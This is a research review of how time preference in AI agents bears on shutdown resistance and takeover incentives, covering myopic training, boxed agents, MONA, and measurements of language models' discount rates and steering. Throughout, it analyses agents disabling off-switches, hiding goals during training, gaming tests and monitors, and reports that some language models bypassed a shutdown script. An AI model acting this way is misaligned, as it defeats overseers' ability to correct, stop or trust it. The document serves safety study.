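An agent will sacrifice more to avoid being switched off when more of its apparent impatience comes from expected shutdown. The last agent would accept a gamble that fails 99 times in 100. If the gamble succeeded, the agent's total weight on the next step would rise from 0.9 to 0.999, and it would start making long-term investments it had turned down. For example, an agent with a total weight of 0.7 per step refuses the earlier investment of 1 that returns 20 after ten steps. If its γ is 0.999 and the rest of the discount comes from the risk of shutdown, that return is worth about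 19.8 once the agent has disabled the switch.

People who try to keep an AI short-sighted by shutting it down often might therefore be misled. They would see it gather fewer resources and start fewer long projects, while its reason to resist them grew stronger. They could remove that reason by credibly promising not to shut the AI down, but this would make it more patient about everything else.

Expected shutdown also doesn't change the value of things that would outlast the AI. An AI that wants paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, can build a factory that keeps running after people switch the AI off. If it faced a 10% risk of shutdown per step, it might drop a project that needed its constant attention and build the factory instead, or build a successor that shared its goal. An AI would discount these plans for its own risk of shutdown only if it cared about rewards it must be running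 to receive.

### Telling the causes apart

Gabaix and Laibson suggest separating the causes of impatience by asking an agent about its beliefs and watching how its behaviour changes as it learns. An agent that expects a reward never to arrive should report a low probability that it will. Experience may raise or lower that probability, making the agent appear more or less patient. Better information makes an agent with poor foresight more patient, but it does not change the underlying discount rate of an agent with pure time preference. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* makes a related distinction in people between doubting that a reward will come and disliking the wait.

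For an AI, this would mean giving it accurate forecasts and a credible assurance that it will keep running, then measuring its choices again. This could fail if the AI didn't believe the assurance, or if it wanted people to think it was permanently impatient and pretended that neither step had made any difference.

A single early measurement of an AI's impatience could lead to badly wrong predictions of its later behaviour. Suppose an AI has a pure discount factor of 0.99 per day, a 5% daily risk of shutdown, and foresight with a = 0.1. Its weight on a reward 30 days away is 0.74 × 0.21 × 0.25, or about 0.04. An AI with perfect foresight, no risk of shutdown and a pure discount factor of about 0.9 would give that reward the same weight. If both later had perfect foresight and no risk of shutdown, the first AI's weight would rise to 0.74, while the second's would stay at about 0.04.

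## Training an AI to be short-sighted

A programmer can write a discount factor into a simple planning program, but not into the goals of a large neural network. Those goals, if the network has any, emerge from training. A developer can only choose how far into the future rewards count during training, and the resulting system may have a different time preference.

### What a discount factor does during training

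In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and an algorithm makes an action more likely if good rewards follow it. The discount factor, γ, sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards. The online post *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that earns an agent a reward of 1 in the present episode (one run of a task) and −10 in the next. With γ = 0, the algorithm credits a press with 1 and makes it more likely. With γ = 0.9 per episode, it credits the press with 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 and makes it less likely.

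Training with γ = 0 should therefore produce a system that presses the button, but the system could press it for different reasons. It might care only about the present episode, or it might want something it can get only after training and press the button so that developers don't modify it. The post distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the system's own reasoning is short-sighted, and warns that the training doesn't guarantee the cognition. The goal of the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, was similarly ambiguous.

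A system can also act as if it were planning ahead even if it was trained only to get the next step right. Language models learn by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they learned from people who planned what they wrote.

The post describes myopic agents as having a "time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0. But in the usual terminology, a discount rate of zero means perfect patience (γ = 1), and γ = 0 corresponds to an infinite discount rate.

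### A sealed room and a fixed deadline

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) specifies an idealised agent's objective exactly, which avoids the uncertainty about what training produces. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent acts to maximise its total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps.

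This agent is perfectly patient within the episode, giving the last step as much weight as the first, but it gives no weight to rewards after the episode ends. It can affect the outside world only after somebody opens the door, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Money, allies or computers outside the room are therefore useless to it, even if it knows how to get them.

A cut-off like this restrains an agent more than exponential discounting does. An agent with γ = 0.99 and an agent that counts only the next 100 steps, all equally, both value a reward of 1 per step at a total of about 100. But if a takeover would yield 10^30 paperclips after 5,000 steps, it is worth about 150 million paperclips to the exponential agent and nothing to the agent with the cut-off. The exponential agent would also start any plan that required no sacrifice and eventually brought a benefit,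 however distant. The agent with the cut-off would be indifferent to such a plan if the benefit came after the cut-off.

The boxed agent still has a reason to defend itself inside the room. If the operator starts to leave with ten steps left, the agent could lose up to 10 units of reward, so it might try to talk the operator into staying. Thornley's proposed agent, by contrast, has no preference about how long it runs. Cohen and colleagues accept that their agent may seek power within the room and that it will aim for convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. They think people can fix this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal. This seems too relaxed if people act on the answers before finding the mistakes, since a convincing but faulty drug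 design could do a lot of harm.

A more technical problem is that the agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory, not the number the operator gave. Both beliefs fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But an agent with the first belief would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the memory after the door opens.

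Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Cohen and colleagues hope that a model needs more memory if it also tracks the effects of the agent's actions on the outside world. Assuming this is true of all sufficiently accurate models, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless ones approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

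The theorem sets no time limit on "eventually", and the evidence for the assumption about memory is only suggestive. Nobody could build this agent, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternative worlds. But as an agent becomes more intelligent, this approach has an advantage over a short half-life. Faster growth can bring a distant prize close enough for an exponential discounter to pursue it, but no amount of intelligence makes outside power useful to an agent whose rewards are already final. The weak point is the room. Its design blocks every known way for information to escape, but a much more intelligent agent might discover another.

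### Reasons for a myopic agent to look ahead

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways in which an agent that cares only about the present might still give up reward now. In one, the agent can press the button that gives 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode. It may assume that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does and made the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it doesn't press, its predecessor probably didn't either, and it gets 0, so not pressing looks better. But the agent's choice can't change what its predecessor did, so an agent that considers only what its own action causes would press.

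Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button gives an agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent running after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000 expects to lose by pressing. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether it is still in training might hide its real goal, because it may already be in a position to benefit from having hidden it.

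The post also describes a hypothetical agent that can give up 1 so that its predecessor gets 10. The agent might do so if it suspected that its predecessor was simulating it to decide whether it should ever exist.

One suggested remedy is to build agents that never reason in these ways. They would consider only the effects of their own actions and always be certain who they are and what time it is. According to the post, such agents might rewrite themselves, because the forbidden reasoning often earns more reward. But an agent with γ = 0 gains nothing from reasoning better at the next step, so this concern applies mainly to agents with some patience.

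A more basic problem is that γ = 0 does not specify what the agent wants now, so knowing that an AI is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Any sequence of actions, however harmful, perfectly fulfils some myopic goal. For example, an agent with the myopic goal of never pressing the button would behave just like a far-sighted one.

### When selection rewards patience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that a training process can produce far-sighted behaviour even when its discount factor is zero. In the experiment, simple programs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each program's opponent was its own previous move. The rewards were as follows.

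| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1, so an exponential discounter should cooperate only if its discount factor, γ, is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0. Programs that learned in the ordinary way almost always ended up defecting, as intended.

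The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner's own algorithm still favoured defection, but the outer loop compared whole learners by their latest reward, and a steady cooperator gets 0 while a steady defector gets −0.5. The outer loop therefore copied the cooperators, although nobody had trained the learners to value future reward.

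The same thing sometimes happened without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates each action's value from the rewards the program has received for it. If the program usually repeats its last move, cooperation mostly earns 0 and defection mostly earns −0.5, so Q-learning can wrongly rate cooperation as the better choice. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the program kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

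Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited a different learner. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in most of the simple tests, although the cooperation rate could still reach 20% with small populations and frequent replacement. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where the outer loop had made programs predict users' clicks more accurately but also change users' interests faster.

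Each program in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, so these results show that the effect is possible but not how common it is in large models. A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that current methods mostly credit individual actions, which should teach a reward-seeking system to defect against its later self. Selection among whole systems might still teach it to cooperate. This fits the 2020 results, but it is a prediction, not a new experiment.

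Developers also choose which whole systems to keep. Suppose a firm runs a new copy of a trading program each day and trains it only on that day's profit. If one version gives up 1 unit of profit each day so that the next day's copy gains 3, it earns 2 units more per day on average. The daily training discourages this sacrifice, but a firm that kept whichever version had earned the most over a year would select for it.

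### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Thornley objected that an agent with γ = 0 would be of little use. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), in which an overseer supplies the foresight.

1. The AI takes one step, such as writing a reply or a set of software tests.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or another model, judges how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.
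3. The AI's reward is the immediate reward for the step plus the overseer's approval.
4. The training algorithm makes the step more or less likely on the basis of this reward alone.

Ordinary training favours the action that maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present step and r₁, r₂, … are the expected rewards for later steps. MONA favours the action that maximises r₀ + A, where A is the overseer's approval.

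Suppose an AI writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded for passing them. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6. Trivial tests earn 0.8, but any program passes them, so the program then earns 1. With γ = 1, ordinary training teaches the AI to write trivial tests, because their total reward is 1.8 rather than 1.5. MONA teaches it to write thorough tests, because it counts only the immediate reward, which is 0.9 rather than 0.8. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the cheating, because a cheat that raises only later rewards adds nothing to the reward for the current step.

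Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three test environments. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model and had only two steps per episode. The third was a small gridworld with longer episodes.

| Task | The cheat | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write correct but very easy tests | High measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
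| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide nationality in the wording | Near-perfect decisions that depended on nationality | About 70% correct, the most possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training still produced a model that described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, so it could infer the nationality from the description at the second step. It did so even when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality. They suspect the model's earlier training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

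The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's judgement with the result that a fixed copy of the model got from each summary. The hidden references to nationality came back, although the training was still myopic. If A equals the expected value of all later rewards, maximising r₀ + A is the same as maximising the whole sum, so the far-sighted incentive returns in full even with γ at 0.

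Using a trained model as the overseer might also weaken the method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the gridworld. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the AI cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA with a perfect overseer, it did not cheat and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the AI also did not cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that trained overseers are safe, because the AI usually failed at the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

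Heath's program also shows that a discount setting can mislead. In the MONA runs with a horizon of one step, the training is completely myopic because the program cuts the AI's experience into pieces one step long. It does this even though it sets γ to 1, which would normally mean perfect patience.

MONA usually gets less of the measured reward than ordinary training. For example, it would have difficulty teaching an AI to play a move like one the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The overseer would probably not approve of such a move. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, because people can still mostly detect their cheating. They intend it for much more capable ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes the loss in performance. It adds that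 most methods for limiting how hard an AI optimises had not been tested in frontier systems, but describes myopic training with approval as an exception.

Under MONA, whether an agent defends itself depends mainly on the overseer's judgement rather than the agent's patience. If the overseer approves when a cleaning robot recharges, the robot learns to recharge without having to value tomorrow's cleaning. Training would teach it to disable its off-switch only if this looked useful to the overseer or brought a reward within the same step. MONA does nothing to stop the robot from learning to mislead the overseer about the present step.

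In an online post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah caution that the method offers no guarantees. An AI's goal may differ from its reward, and a far-sighted AI could take a single action that commits its later selves to a plan. Training would not encourage this, but the kind of AI that does well in training might still do it.

A rapid rise in capability would further weaken the method, because the AI could do more in each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step safely smaller than the smallest one in which the AI could do unacceptable harm. If a step allows ten minutes of work and the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the same step contains almost 17 hours of work at the old speed. The AI would be as myopic as before, but a plan that used to take a hundred steps would now fit into one. Developers would have to keep shortening the steps as the AI improved,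 and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

### Will useful AI systems have long-term goals?

Developers may not need special methods to make AI systems short-sighted. The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2022 that an AI has a reason to transform the world only if it cares enough about distant outcomes, and that many AI systems may not. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not leave the board to gather resources for playing better chess. Omohundro's chess robot does gather resources, but its goal has no deadline. Grace also pointed out that people rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may have little commercial reason to build systems that do. Training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals, but she thought this was far from clear.

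The main reply is that useful work rewards long-term planning. An AI that ran a business or a research project would often have to accept a loss now for a gain months later, and a company whose AI did this well would have an advantage over its competitors.

Training an AI for long tasks requires a high discount factor, γ. Suppose an AI gets its only reward at the end of a 1,000-step task. With γ = 0.99, that reward has a weight of about 0.00004 at the first step, so training would hardly affect how the AI starts. With γ = 0.9999, the weight is about 0.9. The AI can then learn to make early sacrifices for that reward, and these might include effort to keep itself running until the task ends.

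Measurements of recent models support part of this reply. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours of expert work, shows that developers can build systems capable of fairly long tasks, and there is obvious demand for systems that can handle longer ones. But the estimate doesn't imply that a model must care about anything after the task ends. A week-long project requires patience over a week, and few employers need an AI that cares about the next century.

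Training an AI on tasks with deadlines does not settle whether it will care about what happens afterwards. One system might stop caring at the deadline, while another might want its project to keep succeeding indefinitely. If nothing they do during training has any effect after the deadline, they will behave identically, and the training algorithm will have no basis for favouring either. Training on tasks of many different lengths might even favour a goal without a deadline, because no single cut-off would fit them all. Success on long tasks alone does not show which of these goals a system has learned.

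Grace's argument is therefore more reassuring about ambitions that need decades than about self-defence. The language models that bypassed a shutdown script to answer more maths problems only had to look one problem ahead. Even against takeovers, a short-term goal protects people only if a takeover would take longer than the AI's horizon. An AI that cares only about a month-long project has no use for a takeover that takes six months. If self-improvement cut the takeover time to a week, taking control of more computers and factories might become a good way to finish the project.

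## What time preferences language models show

Researchers infer the discount rates of today's language models from the models' choices, because nobody wrote one into them. Most researchers ask a model to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, as psychologists do with people. The answers depend so heavily on how they ask that many of the tested models may not have a single time preference.

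### A questionnaire designed for people

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices, including one between $31 today and $85 in seven days. The scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. A higher k means more impatience, and a reward loses half its value after 1/k days. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so they would value $85 in a week at about $78 now and wait for it.

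All four models had a k below 0.005, so a reward would have to be delayed by more than 200 days to lose half its value, compared with about 77 days for people. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, had a k of 0.0025. The larger Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model all had a k of 0.0016.

The researchers then tried a second method on the two Qwen3 models. For each question, they kept the immediate sum fixed and varied the later one, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find the amount at which the model switched from taking the money now to waiting. The medians in the table cover only the questions where they found a switch.

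| | k from questionnaire | Delay that halves value | Median k from search | Delay that halves value | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days | 0.018 | 56 days | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days | 0.057 | 18 days | 8 of 27 |
| People | 0.013 | 77 days | – | – | – |

On the questionnaire, both models look far more patient than people, and the larger model looks more patient than the smaller one. The search reverses both results. The questionnaire alone is therefore not enough to show that language models are more patient than people, or that larger models are more patient than smaller ones.

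Asking the models to reason before answering made the smaller one, Qwen3-4B, more impatient. It kept choosing the immediate money whatever the alternative, so the search now found a switching point on only 10 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, writing that the $31 "provides immediate access to the money".

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which showed "paradoxical patience" when they told it to play a heroin patient. It chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote that waiting might help with its recovery, whereas real heroin patients discount about twice as steeply as other people. Without the role, reasoning increased the number of switching points from 8 to 12 and lowered the median k only from 0.057 to 0.046, while the mean hardly changed.

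This is very little evidence about intelligence and patience, because it comes from two small models in one family and the most striking result probably reflects what Qwen3-8B had learned from texts about addiction. The written reasoning also did not reliably match the choice. Qwen3-4B, playing the same patient, took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but then chose $925 in 160 days over $47 today. It gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times.

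### Choices with a deadline

A second test checks whether models can use information about time at all. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also set a time horizon, the date by which the choice has to pay off. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so even a perfectly patient chooser should take it.

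About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose the sum that would arrive too late, because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. When the researchers swapped the order, its answer changed in at least 94% of cases. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the late sum 82% of the time with a two-year horizon. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini made the right choice 95% to 100% of the time.

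Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' choices to a simple cut-off rule rather than reasoning, because the models chose the smaller sum at nearly every horizon under ten years and the larger sum at ten years. But correct reasoning would produce the same cut-off, since the larger sum always arrives at year ten. The better evidence for their view is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 to 50 years, when both sums would arrive in time. Moving the larger payment to year three would show whether the cut-off moves with it.

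Some prompts set no horizon, which leaves the model free to show a preference. On these prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 94% of the time, GPT-5.4 88% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. Sonnet's choices depended heavily on the order of the options. It chose the larger sum 94% of the time when the smaller one was listed first, but 17% of the time when the larger one was listed first. Its 55% average is therefore not evidence of a balanced attitude to waiting, and an experimenter who used only one order would have concluded that Sonnet was either very patient or very impatient.

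### Why the studies disagree

In contrast, the earlier paper *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the same hyperbolic formula to choices over sums of up to $1,000 and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Those models were older, but the wide range of delays, from one month to 50 years, may also matter. If an agent discounts exponentially at 20% a year, fitting the hyperbolic formula to its choices gives a k of 0.0005 per day for a 30-day delay and 0.5 for a 50-year delay, a thousand times as much. So unless a model discounts hyperbolically, its k applies only to the delays tested.

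The size of the sums also matters. With k = 0.0025, the questionnaire's estimate for Qwen3-4B, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 now, and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900. The model should therefore have taken the $20,000, but it chose the $100,000 in 97% of cases when no horizon was set. People also choose more patiently when the stakes are large, so the model isn't necessarily confused. But an estimate based on choices over tens of dollars is therefore a poor guide to high-stakes choices such as whether to resist shutdown.

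In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the shape of language models' discount curves. Each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid one to 60 months later. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one badly. The hyperbolic fit was generally better for more capable models.

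The researchers conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", but the shape of a curve doesn't establish this. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.5 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 3%, while an exponential agent with a rate of 1% per month gives it 55%. The hyperbolic agent's weight is larger only at much longer delays than the experiment covered. The researchers also left models with inconsistent curves out of the main analysis. This is sensible for comparing curves, but it makes language models in general look more orderly than they are.

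*Utility Engineering* doesn't establish why GPT-4o's discount curve is hyperbolic. The model may have learned the pattern from human writing, or it may act as if it discounts because it is uncertain about later outcomes, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model. The difference matters because an agent with truly hyperbolic preferences has a reason to lock in the weights it now places on future outcomes, which would make it steadily more patient, while a model that only imitates human answers to questions about money does not.

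Some models don't produce a recognisable discount curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer delays, which, read literally, means it would rather wait longer. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, but discounted only weakly over short delays. The same study found that reasoning made models more consistent on general tests of rational choice, so the formulaic impatience that Rios-Sialer and colleagues saw in Qwen3-4B may come more from their prompts than from reasoning itself.

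The answer format can also hide a model's preference. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models a list of eight choices over small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to reply with only the number of the question at which it would first switch to the later sum. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same number every time, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered.

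The researchers also instructed the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini responded strongly in the instructed direction. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to focus on the future. GPT-4o had produced a smooth discount curve in the first study, which combined many separate choices between two options. The second study asked the model to work through a list and report only a number, which is harder for a model that answers without reasoning first.

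*EconEvals* (2025) shows how to reduce some of these problems. It asks each question 20 times and swaps the options in half of the repetitions. In separate prompts, it tells the model which interest rate to apply and checks whether the model's choices match that rate. If the model can't apply a stated rate, its choices on the other questions probably don't reveal its own rate either.

Across these studies, more capable models often give more regular answers, in that they respect deadlines and their choices fit a curve. The studies disagree on whether more capable models are also more patient.

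### Changing time preference from the inside

Researchers can also alter a model's time preference without retraining it. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) gave Qwen3-32B questions with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as whether a project plan should consider the next 30 days or the next 10 years. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each answer, and subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. They could then add this difference to the model's activity while it wrote to push it towards the long term, or subtract it to push it towards the short term.

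The researchers then tested the model on a different kind of question, in which a user asks whether to take some money now or a larger sum later. Averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, the unaltered model was indifferent when the later sum was 2.67 times the immediate one. The strongest push towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and the strongest push towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. At a ten-year delay, the model under the short-term push always took the immediate money, even when the later sum was 100 times as large. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects that did not consistently favour either direction.

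Rios-Sialer and colleagues had earlier found a weaker effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse. Justin Shenk is an author of both papers, so their results are not fully independent.

It is unclear whether the change affects only time preference. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that the long-term answers in the training questions were also more abstract and more concerned with prevention, and that the short-term ones were more urgent. Their strongest pushes were also large, roughly a third to two thirds of the normal size of the model's internal activity.

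Steering also affected the model's competence. On a travel-planning test, the model's itineraries passed more of the common-sense checks after a moderate push towards the long term, and fewer after pushes towards the short term. They also passed fewer after the strongest long-term push, probably because it disrupted the model's writing. This is a small example of the trade-off Thornley describes, in which an agent has to be patient to be useful. A developer who steered a model to be impatient would probably get worse plans, and anyone who could modify the running model could reverse the change.

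Monitoring might be a more promising use. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could tell short-term answers from long-term ones with 99% accuracy from the activity in one layer of their model. They suggest monitoring such signals while a model is in use and intervening if they drift. This would be valuable if an AI had a reason to misreport its time preference. But detecting that a model is processing a long-term answer is much easier than measuring how much it would give up for a distant reward.

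### Do choices about money predict self-defence?

Hypothetical questions about money measure people's time preferences fairly well. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared real and hypothetical payments in the laboratory, in the field and online, and found the same time preferences with both. People can answer such questions because they know what they would do with the money, but a language model has no obvious use for it. Tak and colleagues publish the reasoning that Qwen3-4B produced when it had to choose between $20 and $30. The model wrote that an AI cannot receive money and that "Indifferent" was the correct response, but then answered $30.

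Several of the experiments include no question about the model's own preferences. Mráz and Shenk had a user ask the model for advice, so the answers may reflect what it has learned about sound personal finance. A model could advise everyone to save for retirement and still give no weight to anything after the current conversation.

Even if the answers did reveal the model's own preferences, they would cover the wrong timescale. At k = 0.0025 per day, a reward an hour away keeps 99.99% of its value. Turning down $620 in a week for $31 today implies a k of at least 2.7. At 2.7, a reward an hour away would still keep about 90% of its value. By this measure, nearly every model in these studies would be patient enough to protect an hour's work. An AI with the proposed one-second half-life would almost never wait for money at any delay in the questionnaire. Neither would an AI with a one-hour half-life,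 so the questionnaire could not distinguish between them.

Of these studies, the one by Mazeika and colleagues comes closest to measuring self-defence alongside time preference. In a separate experiment, they described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked how much the model liked those futures compared with others. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This resembles goal preservation, but the models only stated preferences and had no chance to act on them. The researchers say the results do not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

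They report this finding separately from the discounting result and don't test for a link. A correlation across models would be hard to interpret because the hyperbolic fit and the aversion to change both increase with capability, so larger models could show both without either causing the other.

Steering offers a better test because it changes one model without altering its size or training. Researchers could steer a model towards the short term, give it a chance to avoid a shutdown, and see whether it took that chance less often than it did without steering. They would need to check that steering hadn't simply made the model worse at noticing or carrying out the option. Avoiding the shutdown would also have to require a sacrifice, since impatience does little to discourage resistance that requires none.

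### When shutdown comes before the task ends

In 2025, some language models bypassed a shutdown script to answer more maths problems. They did not need long-term goals to do this, because even a model with a very short time horizon has a reason to avoid a shutdown that falls within it.

Suppose an AI has three problems left to solve, each worth 1 and each taking ten seconds. It is about to be shut down, and to avoid this it would have to give up a tenth of the reward for one problem. The remaining work is worth γ + γ² + γ³, where γ is its discount factor per problem. The AI would resist if this exceeds 0.1, which requires γ above about 0.09, or a half-life above roughly three seconds. An AI that didn't discount within the task but cared about nothing after it would value the remaining work at 3, so it would resist too.

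The same task-limited AI would have no reason to resist a shutdown scheduled for after the last problem, so developers could schedule routine shutdowns between tasks. But people are most likely to need an off-switch in the middle of a task, when they dislike what the AI is doing. Making the AI's horizon shorter than the task would help, though it would also make the AI worse at the task.

There are also explanations other than time preference for what those language models did. An instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated interference by two of the three models that interfered most. The instruction didn't change how much work was left or when the shutdown would happen, so a fixed discount rate alone could not explain the difference. The models may have weighed one instruction against another or counted obedience as part of doing the task well.

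Tests of this kind could still measure a time preference if researchers varied the amount of work left and the reward the AI would lose by interfering with its shutdown. With one problem left, an AI with γ = 0.5 per problem would give up at most half a problem's reward to keep running, and one with γ = 0.99 would give up almost a whole problem's reward. With ten problems left, the first would give up about one problem's reward and the second about 9.5. An AI that gave up reward to avoid shutdown after finishing its last problem would have to value something beyond the task. Researchers would have to leave any mention of completing every problem out of the instructions, because an obedient AI with no time preference of its own would also try harder to continue when more work remained.
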